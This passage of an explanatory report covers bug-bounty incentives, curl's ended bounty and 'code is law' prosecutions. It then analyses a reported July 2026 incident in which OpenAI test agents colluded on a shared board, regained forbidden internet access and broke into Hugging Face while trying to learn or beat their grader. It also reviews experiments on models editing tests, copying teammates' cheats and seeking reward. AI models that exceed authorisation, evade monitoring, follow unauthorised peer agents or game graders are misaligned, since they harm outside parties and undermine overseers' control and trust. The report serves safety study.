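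Reporting a flaw is sometimes impossible. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two contracts in their scan. One set of developers never replied, and the researchers could find no way to contact the other, which they describe as a common problem on blockchains. They were therefore offered nothing for reporting these flaws.

Some attackers take the money first and discuss the bounty afterwards. According to Townhall's *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist* (2026), Jonathan Spalletta took about $1.4 million from Uranium Finance on 8 April 2021, then made the exchange let him keep some $386,000 of it as what US prosecutors called a "sham bug bounty". That is 28% of the takings, well above the 10% in Gervais and Zhou's model. A project that negotiates like this makes stealing first a better option for attackers than reporting the flaw honestly. Despite the deal, Spalletta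 used another flaw to take about $53.3 million twenty days after the first theft, and the exchange closed.

An owner could promise to pay only for bug reports, never for returning stolen money. The promise is hard to keep, because once the money is gone, getting 72% of it back is better than getting nothing.

### The end of curl's bounty

Bounties also attract people who have found nothing. The best-known case in ordinary software is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The curl project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, counted 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards, and considered the scheme a success for most of that time. Then reports written with AI began to arrive in large numbers, and many used convincing technical language to describe flaws that did not exist. The share of reports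 that were real fell from over 15% to under 5% in 2025, and curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

The payoffs explain why so many reports came in. The average reward was around $1,150, so a report with a one-in-a-hundred chance of acceptance was worth about $11.50 to its sender. Hardly anyone would bother for that amount when a false report took a day to write, but an AI model can write one for a few cents. The project's volunteers have to read every report. If three of them each spend an hour on every report, they spend 20 hours for each real flaw they find when 15% of reports are real, and 60 hours when 5% are.

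This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the grader is a person. A detailed, well-written report used to be a sign that somebody had studied the code, but AI has made such reports easy to produce without studying it.

Ending the reward removes the gain from sending junk reports, but it also ends pay for the researchers who found the 87 flaws. Curl still accepts unpaid reports, and relies on people who want the credit or want the software to be safe. It also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste its time, which matters to a researcher with a reputation but does very little to deter someone who can open a new account.

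Another proposal is to require a deposit, which the project returns if the report is made in good faith or proves correct. Suppose the deposit is $50, the reward is $1,000 and the project keeps the deposit whenever it rejects a report. A sender with a 1% chance of being right loses $39.50 on average, while an expert with a 60% chance gains $580. But the project earns $50 by rejecting a report and pays $1,000 if it accepts one, so researchers have to trust its judgment. A deposit also shuts out people who can't spare the money or have no easy way to send it.

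Projects can instead demand a demonstration of the exploit. This works well for smart contracts because the project can try the claimed exploit on a copy of the blockchain. A1 checks its own findings this way, which filters out flaws that language models tend to invent. This is harder for a program like curl, because a demonstration can crash the program without showing that an attacker could gain anything. A person still has to decide whether the crash matters.

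### "Code is law"

The finder's choice also depends on whether exploiting a flaw is a crime. Some people in cryptocurrency hold that "code is law", meaning that whatever a smart contract permits is allowed. On this view, a smart contract has no loopholes, because it has no purpose apart from its code.

Mango Markets, an exchange run by smart contracts, became the test case. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of Mango's token, borrowed against his inflated holdings and withdrew about $110 million of other users' money. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". He later returned $67 million in a settlement with Mango's governing body, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud.

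In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, on grounds narrower than "code is law". He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had held the trial in New York without tying the trading closely enough to it, as Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains. He did not acquit Eisenberg on those two charges, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the government could prosecute him again.

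Eisenberg was acquitted only of wire fraud, which requires a false statement. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button involved a promise to repay. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, since the platform measured its value automatically.

Eisenberg had also traded on other platforms to move the price. The court assessed those trades by their effect on the wider market, not by Mango's rules, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025).

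Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a filing that December that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also pointed out that people controlled the software and had paused it in response to the attack, as DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports. The appeal appears to have been undecided in November 2026, when another New York judge relied on the ruling.

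After a jury failed to agree on a verdict, that judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who had taken about $25 million from automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. Clarke found that the brothers had made no false statement that mattered, and that frustrating the "spirit" of a system is not in itself fraud, according to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026). She left open whether they had acted morally or broken some other law, as Protos' *Code is Law* notes.

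Spalletta tried a similar defence and lost. His lawyers argued that he had used only functions that Uranium's contracts offered to the public, without stolen passwords or malicious code. In October 2026 a New York jury took just over two hours to convict him, according to The Straits Times' *Pokemon collector found guilty in US$55 million crypto hack case*. The charges probably made the difference. Prosecutors had accused him of computer fraud and money laundering, not wire fraud, so the case did not depend on whether he had lied to anyone.

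Someone deciding whether to exploit a flaw therefore can't count on the defence that the code allowed it, but the chance of a conviction depends heavily on which charge prosecutors choose. Exchanges could raise that chance by adopting binding terms of use. Clarke contrasted Ethereum with regulated markets, whose rules forbid traders to place orders they intend to cancel, and Steptoe's lawyers think that binding terms might have brought the brothers' case closer to that kind of fraud. Written terms would not stop an anonymous attacker nobody can find, but they cost far less than a bounty.

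## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

People exploit smart contracts for money, but the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that took part in breaking into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026 were trying to pass a test. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed.

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model and each meant to work alone on one task. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to attack anyone outside the test. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

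Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that accompanied it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared OpenAI server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents in a hacking test, but let the test continue |
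| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and regain access to the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and most of those on the board join in |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
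| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to the break-in |

OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part five days later.

### Tasks that no model had solved

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and names a weakness in it. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, that proves it broke in. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking.

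Before July, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to any of 198 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents had more reason to look for help, and more time to find the board because an agent stops running once it solves its task.

Many of the tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the named weakness can't be used in an attack. That is more than 22%, but both figures could be right if models sometimes found a flag by another route.

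The test gave credit only for flags, so an agent that correctly reported that its task was impossible would have scored zero, the same as one that failed. Agents lost nothing by continuing to try, and some had enough computing budget to do so for days. OpenAI found that some agents turned to increasingly risky strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.

### Why a correct answer was not enough

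Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to compute the flag for any task from information that ExploitGym's makers had published. They could now produce a correct answer without hacking anything. But under the rules in the ExploitGym paper, which some of the agents had read online, an agent passes only if it submits the right flag and a second AI model judges that it got the flag through the named weakness. The agents' instructions also included a warning that any other approach would fail.

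OpenAI's version of the grader never made the second check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed, and the attack could not improve their scores.

OpenAI calls this a failed case of metagaming, which means reasoning about how the grader works rather than about the task. The agents had reasoned correctly about the published grader, but OpenAI was using a different one. They could not easily discover this, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether a computed flag had passed.

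In effect, the agents were told to expect an inspection that nobody carried out. On the tram line, such a bluff would deter fare dodging cheaply as long as passengers believed it, because a passenger who fears an inspector can buy a ticket. But an agent with an impossible task could not complete it honestly, so if it believed in the check, it could either accept a zero or try to defeat the check.

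### What the agents were looking for

The evidence about the agents' motives is the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined about 1,300 records of this reasoning with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had an AI model list every motive it could find for the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The table gives the main ones.

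| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Logins or computing resources for general use | 66 |
| Seeing what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, the software developer Simon Willison, working from the first public documents, described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers (Willison, 2026). Later evidence partly supports this description. Understanding the grader was the main motive of about 60% of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive of about 30%. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent that expected a check on its method would want a genuine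 solution for the same reason that it wanted to understand the grader. METR notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether attacking it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

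### How much the investigators could see

Three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had invited them for two days and extended the visit when they needed more data. It chose the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore left out the first message boards in May and the agents' further attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

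The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had shut down after the attack. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove anything confidential from the report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the model. According to METR, the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, to read them. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. These problems are most likely to affect the motives in the table, which the investigators had no time to check closely. The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable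 because they come largely from logs.

METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. OpenAI had less direct influence over METR than a manufacturer has over a testing laboratory it pays. But an investigator that depends on a company for access has some reason to be polite, even if it stands by its conclusions, as METR does.

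Others had already asked for more information. Fortune published *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) in July, when OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI and independent firms published their reports on 26 August, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed some details.

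### A threshold for attacking

In October, *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) tried to explain the attack mathematically. In a mean field game, each player has too little influence to change the outcome alone and responds to the combined behavior of all the players. This model suits the attack, in which hundreds of nearly identical agents read the same message board.

The first decision in the model is whether to read the board. Let π be an agent's estimate of the chance that the grader checks how the agent got the flag, and let a pass be worth 1. An agent that takes a computed flag from the board passes only if there is no check, so its expected payoff is 1 − π, or 0.4 if π is 60%.

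An agent with an impossible task would otherwise score 0, so it gains 0.4 by reading the board. An agent that is sure of solving its task would otherwise score 1, so it loses 0.6. It cannot ignore the computed flag and solve the task honestly, because the agents expected the grader to find that flag in their records and fail them. They called an agent in this position "poisoned". This difference in payoffs could explain why unsolved tasks dominated the board. However, few agents can have been certain of solving a hard task, so those with solvable tasks had less to lose than the model implies.

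The next decision is whether to attack. In the model, an attacker hopes to alter the record of how it got the flag, so that it would pass even if the grader checked. The other symbols are:

- η (eta), the rate at which an attacker expects somebody to stop it, which would leave it with a score of 0
- ψ (psi), the rate at which a single attacker expects to gain the means of altering its own record
- a, the rate at which attackers bring closer a general method that would work for everyone
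- M, the largest number of agents on the board at one time, as a share of all that ever joined (572 of 1,206, or 0.47, in July)
- ε (epsilon), the weight that an agent gives to the benefit of the others, from 0 to just under 1

The product εaM is what an attack is worth to an agent because it helps the others. At any moment, attacking is worthwhile if

π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η

The left side is the gain if the grader checks, when an altered record would turn a fail into a pass. The right side is the loss if it does not check. In that case the computed flag would have passed, and an attacker that somebody stopped would have thrown the pass away. If the grader does check, getting stopped costs the agent nothing, because it was going to fail anyway. Solving for π gives

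π > η / (η + ψ + εaM)

Graber proves that an agent attacks only if its belief exceeds this threshold, where M is the peak number on the board. With η = 1, ψ = 1 and εaM = 2, the threshold is 0.25. At that belief, the expected gain is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and the expected loss is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so attacking breaks even.

| Situation | η | ψ + εaM | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 3 | 25% |
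| Altering records becomes harder | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Agents expect capture at twice the rate | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Agents give no weight to one another | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Nobody can alter the records | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Doubling the expected rate of capture has the same effect as halving what attackers can achieve. Above the threshold, some agents will generally attack, but the formula does not give the number. With the starting values, all of them eventually attack once their belief exceeds 50%, because the chance to alter their own records then justifies the risk.

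Agents that are nearly certain of a check are very hard to deter, because they expect to fail and so have almost nothing to lose. At a belief of 90%, η would have to rise from 1 to 27 before attacking stopped being worthwhile, since 0.9 × 3 and 0.1 × 27 both equal 2.7. Becker's fines similarly do little to deter an offender who owns nothing.

### What the model cannot explain

The threshold is a theorem about the model. Nobody has measured what the agents of July 2026 believed or what risk they expected, so Graber looked for parameter values that would reproduce when they joined the attack.

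For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents on the board were taking part. The share then rose to about 92% in roughly 13 hours. The basic model, in which all the agents hold the same belief, did not produce the long first stage in any of 3,454 solutions with different values. It also fitted the growing number of attackers about 25% worse than a simple S-shaped curve with no theory behind it.

A later version does much better. It lets the agents differ in how strongly they believe in the check, and it uses the recorded times of six discoveries that made an attack more promising. Agents that are almost certain of a check attack from the start, others join after one of the discoveries, and the most doubtful never attack. This version reproduces five of the six features that Graber wanted to explain, with about half the error of the S-shaped curve. The discovery times give it an advantage over the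 basic model, which does not include them. However, it still has only about 83% of the agents attacking at the end.

In this version the agents do not affect one another, so a is 0, εaM disappears, and the threshold becomes η/(η + ψ). Graber acknowledges that this is no longer a game. The basic model predicted free-riding, because each extra attacker brings the general method closer and makes waiting more attractive. METR noticed no such free-riding, and even found agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The evidence therefore supports what the theory says about belief and opportunity better than what it says about the agents' influence on one another.

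The model also cannot explain why the discoveries came when they did. About a dozen agents made them, and some of these directed many others, whereas a mean field game treats the players as interchangeable. Graber suggests modeling a few leaders with a large crowd of followers, but leaves that for later research. The theory doesn't cover how the attack ended either. About a fifth of the runs stopped within the same 15 minutes on 12 July, probably because something external ended them.

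Another difference is that the model's attackers are trying to find a way to alter their records, while nearly all of the agents in July were looking for information about the grader. If they had found OpenAI's actual grader, they would have learned that their computed flags were good enough, and most would have had no further reason to attack.

### Would publishing the scoring rules help?

If a mistaken belief about the grader led to the attack, whether telling the agents the truth would help depends on what the truth is, because the threshold depends only on what they believe. Graber suggests in passing that the lesson is to publish the truth rather than randomise checks as the airport police do, but the paper's conclusion advises against announcing that a grader is lenient.

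| What the grader does | What the agents believe | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any correct flag | It checks the method | Agents attack, but gain nothing by it (July 2026) |
| Accepts any correct flag | The truth | Agents have no reason to attack, and submit computed flags |
| Checks the method, using records that agents can alter | The truth | Agents have a strong reason to attack, and may gain by it |
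| Checks the method, using records that agents cannot alter | The truth | Agents cannot gain a pass by attacking, and computed flags fail |

Publishing the truth about OpenAI's grader would have produced the second result. The agents could compute the flag for any task, so they could have passed every task, although OpenAI's models together had only ever solved 78% of them. Cheating on a test does less harm than breaking into another company, but OpenAI would no longer have learned which models could hack, and the models would have looked more dangerous than they were. A developer that used such a grader in training would also be rewarding the model for cheating.

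Adding the missing check and announcing it could be worse. The agents would have been as likely to attack as before, and any agent that altered its record could have turned a fail into a pass. Because OpenAI did not run the check, they had nothing to gain.

Graber therefore emphasizes protecting the records from the agents above all. If neither a single attacker nor the whole group can alter them, and attacking carries some risk, no agent attacks at any belief short of certainty. Graber admits this is nearly true by definition, since the model gives an attacker no other way to gain. The real agents also sought logins, solutions and information about the grader, and securing the records would not have removed those reasons to attack.

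The other recommendation is to make detection believable. A developer could plant decoy passwords that no honest agent would use and that set off an alarm when tried. This raises η and leaves the test credible, but agents have to see such alarms work sometimes. In July they could watch one another attack for days without consequences.

An evaluator could explain the scoring rule in full and keep the values that generate the flags secret, much as the airport police can reveal the odds of a patrol but not the day's schedule. ExploitGym explained that the method counts, which an honest participant needs to know, but it also published enough for the agents to compute the flags, which helped only cheats. Explaining how a check detects cheating is riskier than explaining the rule. Graber cites an experiment in which agents that got feedback after a reviewer caught them evaded the next review more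 often.

### Security, training and other agents' goals

Graber's model assumes that the agents could reach Hugging Face and that they would cheat if cheating benefited them. Neither condition was inevitable, and other explanations of the attack focus on how they came to be true.

One of them is weak security. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes how agents got into OpenAI's package server before they attacked anyone else, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the signs the company missed. On 27 June, the staff who traced the alert already knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who dealt with the crash a week later did not realize that the agents were cooperating. After the tests resumed, the agents got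 back onto the internet in about a day. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch them until six days after Hugging Face locked them out, so the chance of detection during the attack was close to zero.

OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers' versions have. In a later experiment, it found that giving the model ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is some of the best evidence about what caused the attack, because OpenAI changed the conditions and measured the result. It also counts against explaining the attack by incentives alone, since the model became far less likely to break in while facing the same kind of task.

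OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim may overstate how well the monitors would have done in July or would do against a different kind of attack.

Another explanation is that training had rewarded cheating. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it and earned a high reward. The earlier message board and the unintended internet access also existed while the research model was being trained. OpenAI believes that the habit of leaving messages grew out of training agents to work in teams.

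This explanation is plausible, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the missing protections. The cheating rose before the attack, and OpenAI says only that it may have contributed. Outsiders cannot check, because the investigation did not cover training. The research model's training also cannot be the whole explanation, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta reported in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, so such attacks do not require OpenAI's particular model or grader.

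The agents also adopted one another's goals. One paused, objecting that its task did not authorise an attack on Hugging Face. Another then posted permission to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although neither agent had the authority to approve the attack. Some agents began to work for what they called the "swarm" and lost track of their own tasks. Others read the same messages, concluded that the attack was unethical and left.

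The motives in METR's table suggest that this explains how the attack was organised better than why it appealed to agents. Only 25 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping others, while 97 wanted to know about the grader. But many agents may have got that interest from the board too, where they warned one another that a computed flag might not count. Graber proposes comparing agents that arrived in the same hour with the same budget to see whether those with assignments attacked sooner, but the published data do not show which agents had assignments.

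### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026). In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run and the release of its next model, Astra. It now isolates agents more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It also monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. When one of the most serious alarms goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

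In Graber's threshold, better isolation lowers ψ and a, and monitoring raises η if the agents come to expect it. But OpenAI is also relying more on graders that assess how an agent completed its task. That should make agents more confident that somebody checks their methods, which raises π and the temptation to tamper with the evidence. The new graders are therefore safer if the isolation holds.

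OpenAI's graders now also reward models for correctly reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives an agent the honest option it lacked in July. If π is 60%, submitting a computed flag is worth 0.4. A credit of 0.5 for correctly reporting an impossible task would be worth more and carry no risk.

The grader has to know which tasks are impossible, and even ExploitGym has only an estimate. If the grader gave 0.5 for every report that a task was impossible, an agent with a 30% chance of solving a hard task would score higher on average by giving up. If it gave credit only for tasks experts had confirmed to be impossible, agents stuck on other tasks would still have an incentive to cheat. OpenAI could begin with tasks it has broken on purpose, although models might learn to recognise those.

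OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them, and to stay within their original task when they come across passwords or persuasive peers. There is little outside evidence yet on how well this works. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, but this is inconclusive because Astra usually treated its tools' results as made up.

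## Experiments on what makes AI models cheat

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, shared a message board with many other agents and had previously been rewarded for cheating. These influences acted together, so the attack cannot show how much each one mattered. Experimenters can test this by changing one influence at a time.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by violating its instructions. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests that check the code. In one version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 where the task description implies 4. In the other, an extra test contradicts an existing one. Correct code fails either way, so the cheating rate is the share of tasks that a model passes.

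The benchmark has 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects. When one test in a repair task was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the short problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the output needed to pass, or created an object that counted as equal to everything.

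The table shows what happened when the researchers varied the conditions, using the version with contradictory tests.

| Task and conditions | GPT-5 | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% | – |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% | – |
| Repairs, loose instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Repairs, strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
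| Repairs, strict instructions and a way to decline | 9% | 12% | a smaller drop |

Both the loose and the strict instructions told the model not to modify the tests. The strict ones also told it to stop if a test was flawed, explain the flaw and not shape the code to pass. A ban on editing tests leaves other ways to cheat. The strict wording covered those too and gave the model an alternative. On the short problems, the strict wording did not significantly change scores on the original, solvable versions. It helped much less with the repairs.

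For the repairs, giving models a way to decline worked better. They could end a run by submitting a phrase that asked for a human to step in. Without this option, they had to continue for a fixed number of turns while the program reported failed tests. The option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Facing fewer failures cannot explain that drop, because allowing repeated attempts raised cheating only from 33% to 38% on average. Having an approved action to take probably mattered more.

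Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but the models then did worse on solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests avoided most of that decline. This worked well for Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and less well for models that used other methods.

Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of harder ones. They suggest that even cheating requires some understanding of the code. In the deterrence condition, a harder task raises c, the cost of the attempt. One might expect the reverse from ExploitGym, where unsolved tasks dominated the agents' message board.

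These models date from 2025, and current ones cheat at very different rates. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward-hacking rates that the security company Gray Swan measured in 25 scenarios. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios differ from ImpossibleBench's, so the figures can't be used to measure how much any company has improved. They do show that a very capable model can cheat rarely, at least in tests.

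Instructions against cheating also have less predictable effects than GPT-5's results suggest. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of tests on Claude models, such an instruction lowered Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a similar instruction lowered that model's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%).

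### Copying a teammate

Many agents now work in teams and read one another's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used problems from ImpossibleBench to test whether cheating spreads this way. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Every agent was told not to tailor its code to the tests, and could write "ABORT" and explain why.

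When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. This file was empty in the first round, yet 33% cheated. The main cause seems to have been a sentence in the team's instructions that said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty file but not the sentence.

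Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may make any agent likely to cheat, which would exaggerate the difference. Vaid therefore also planted files that differed only in the number of accepted cheats.

| OpenAI model | No cheat in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
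| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing it a method or by suggesting that the method is allowed. The method alone had some effect. When lone agents saw working code with no author or label, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. The label also mattered, as copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author.

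Most agents still copied the cheat, perhaps because the automatic system would have rejected correct code too, since it failed the faulty test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even then, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results cheated, a far higher share than among agents working alone.

Warnings from honest teammates helped most when the system had not yet accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if an earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. In a separate test without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2.

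Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents stayed honest, and nothing was labelled. Over three rounds, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted files, because Vaid assigned only the first cheater and did not randomise which other neighbours cheated. The spread also depended on the task, as all 3,055 agents followed the rules when networks worked on a second problem.

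Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so the influence came from what remained in the conversation.

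About four-fifths of the agents ran Luna, so the results describe that model best. Opus 5.5's clean record may not extend to other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Working for the grader

A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, researchers need a case in which the two goals conflict. Describing the conflict in the prompt is not enough, because the model may recognise the test and choose the answer it predicts will look good.

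Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the models' beliefs instead. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

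rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

where users or the developer always want the opposite of what the grader wants. Without that opposition, a model might infer that users share the grader's taste, and follow the grader in order to please them.

The clearest result comes from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

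Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average gap on coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. As a basic check of the method, Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method identified whom each model had been trained to please.

The growth during o3's training varied between tasks, and it may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the failed replication does not show which difference matters.

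### How training spreads a trait

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω (omega) be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. If the scoring of the trait stays fixed, its average level changes by

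Cov(ω, s)

the covariance of the two, which is positive when training favours answers that show the trait. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. If a step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.95, the share rises to 24%. The equation gives the same increase, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. It makes no difference whether reasoning about the grader caused the higher scores or merely accompanied them.

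In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. A model that is poor at arithmetic would have scored better in training by following suggestions than by guessing among the four options.

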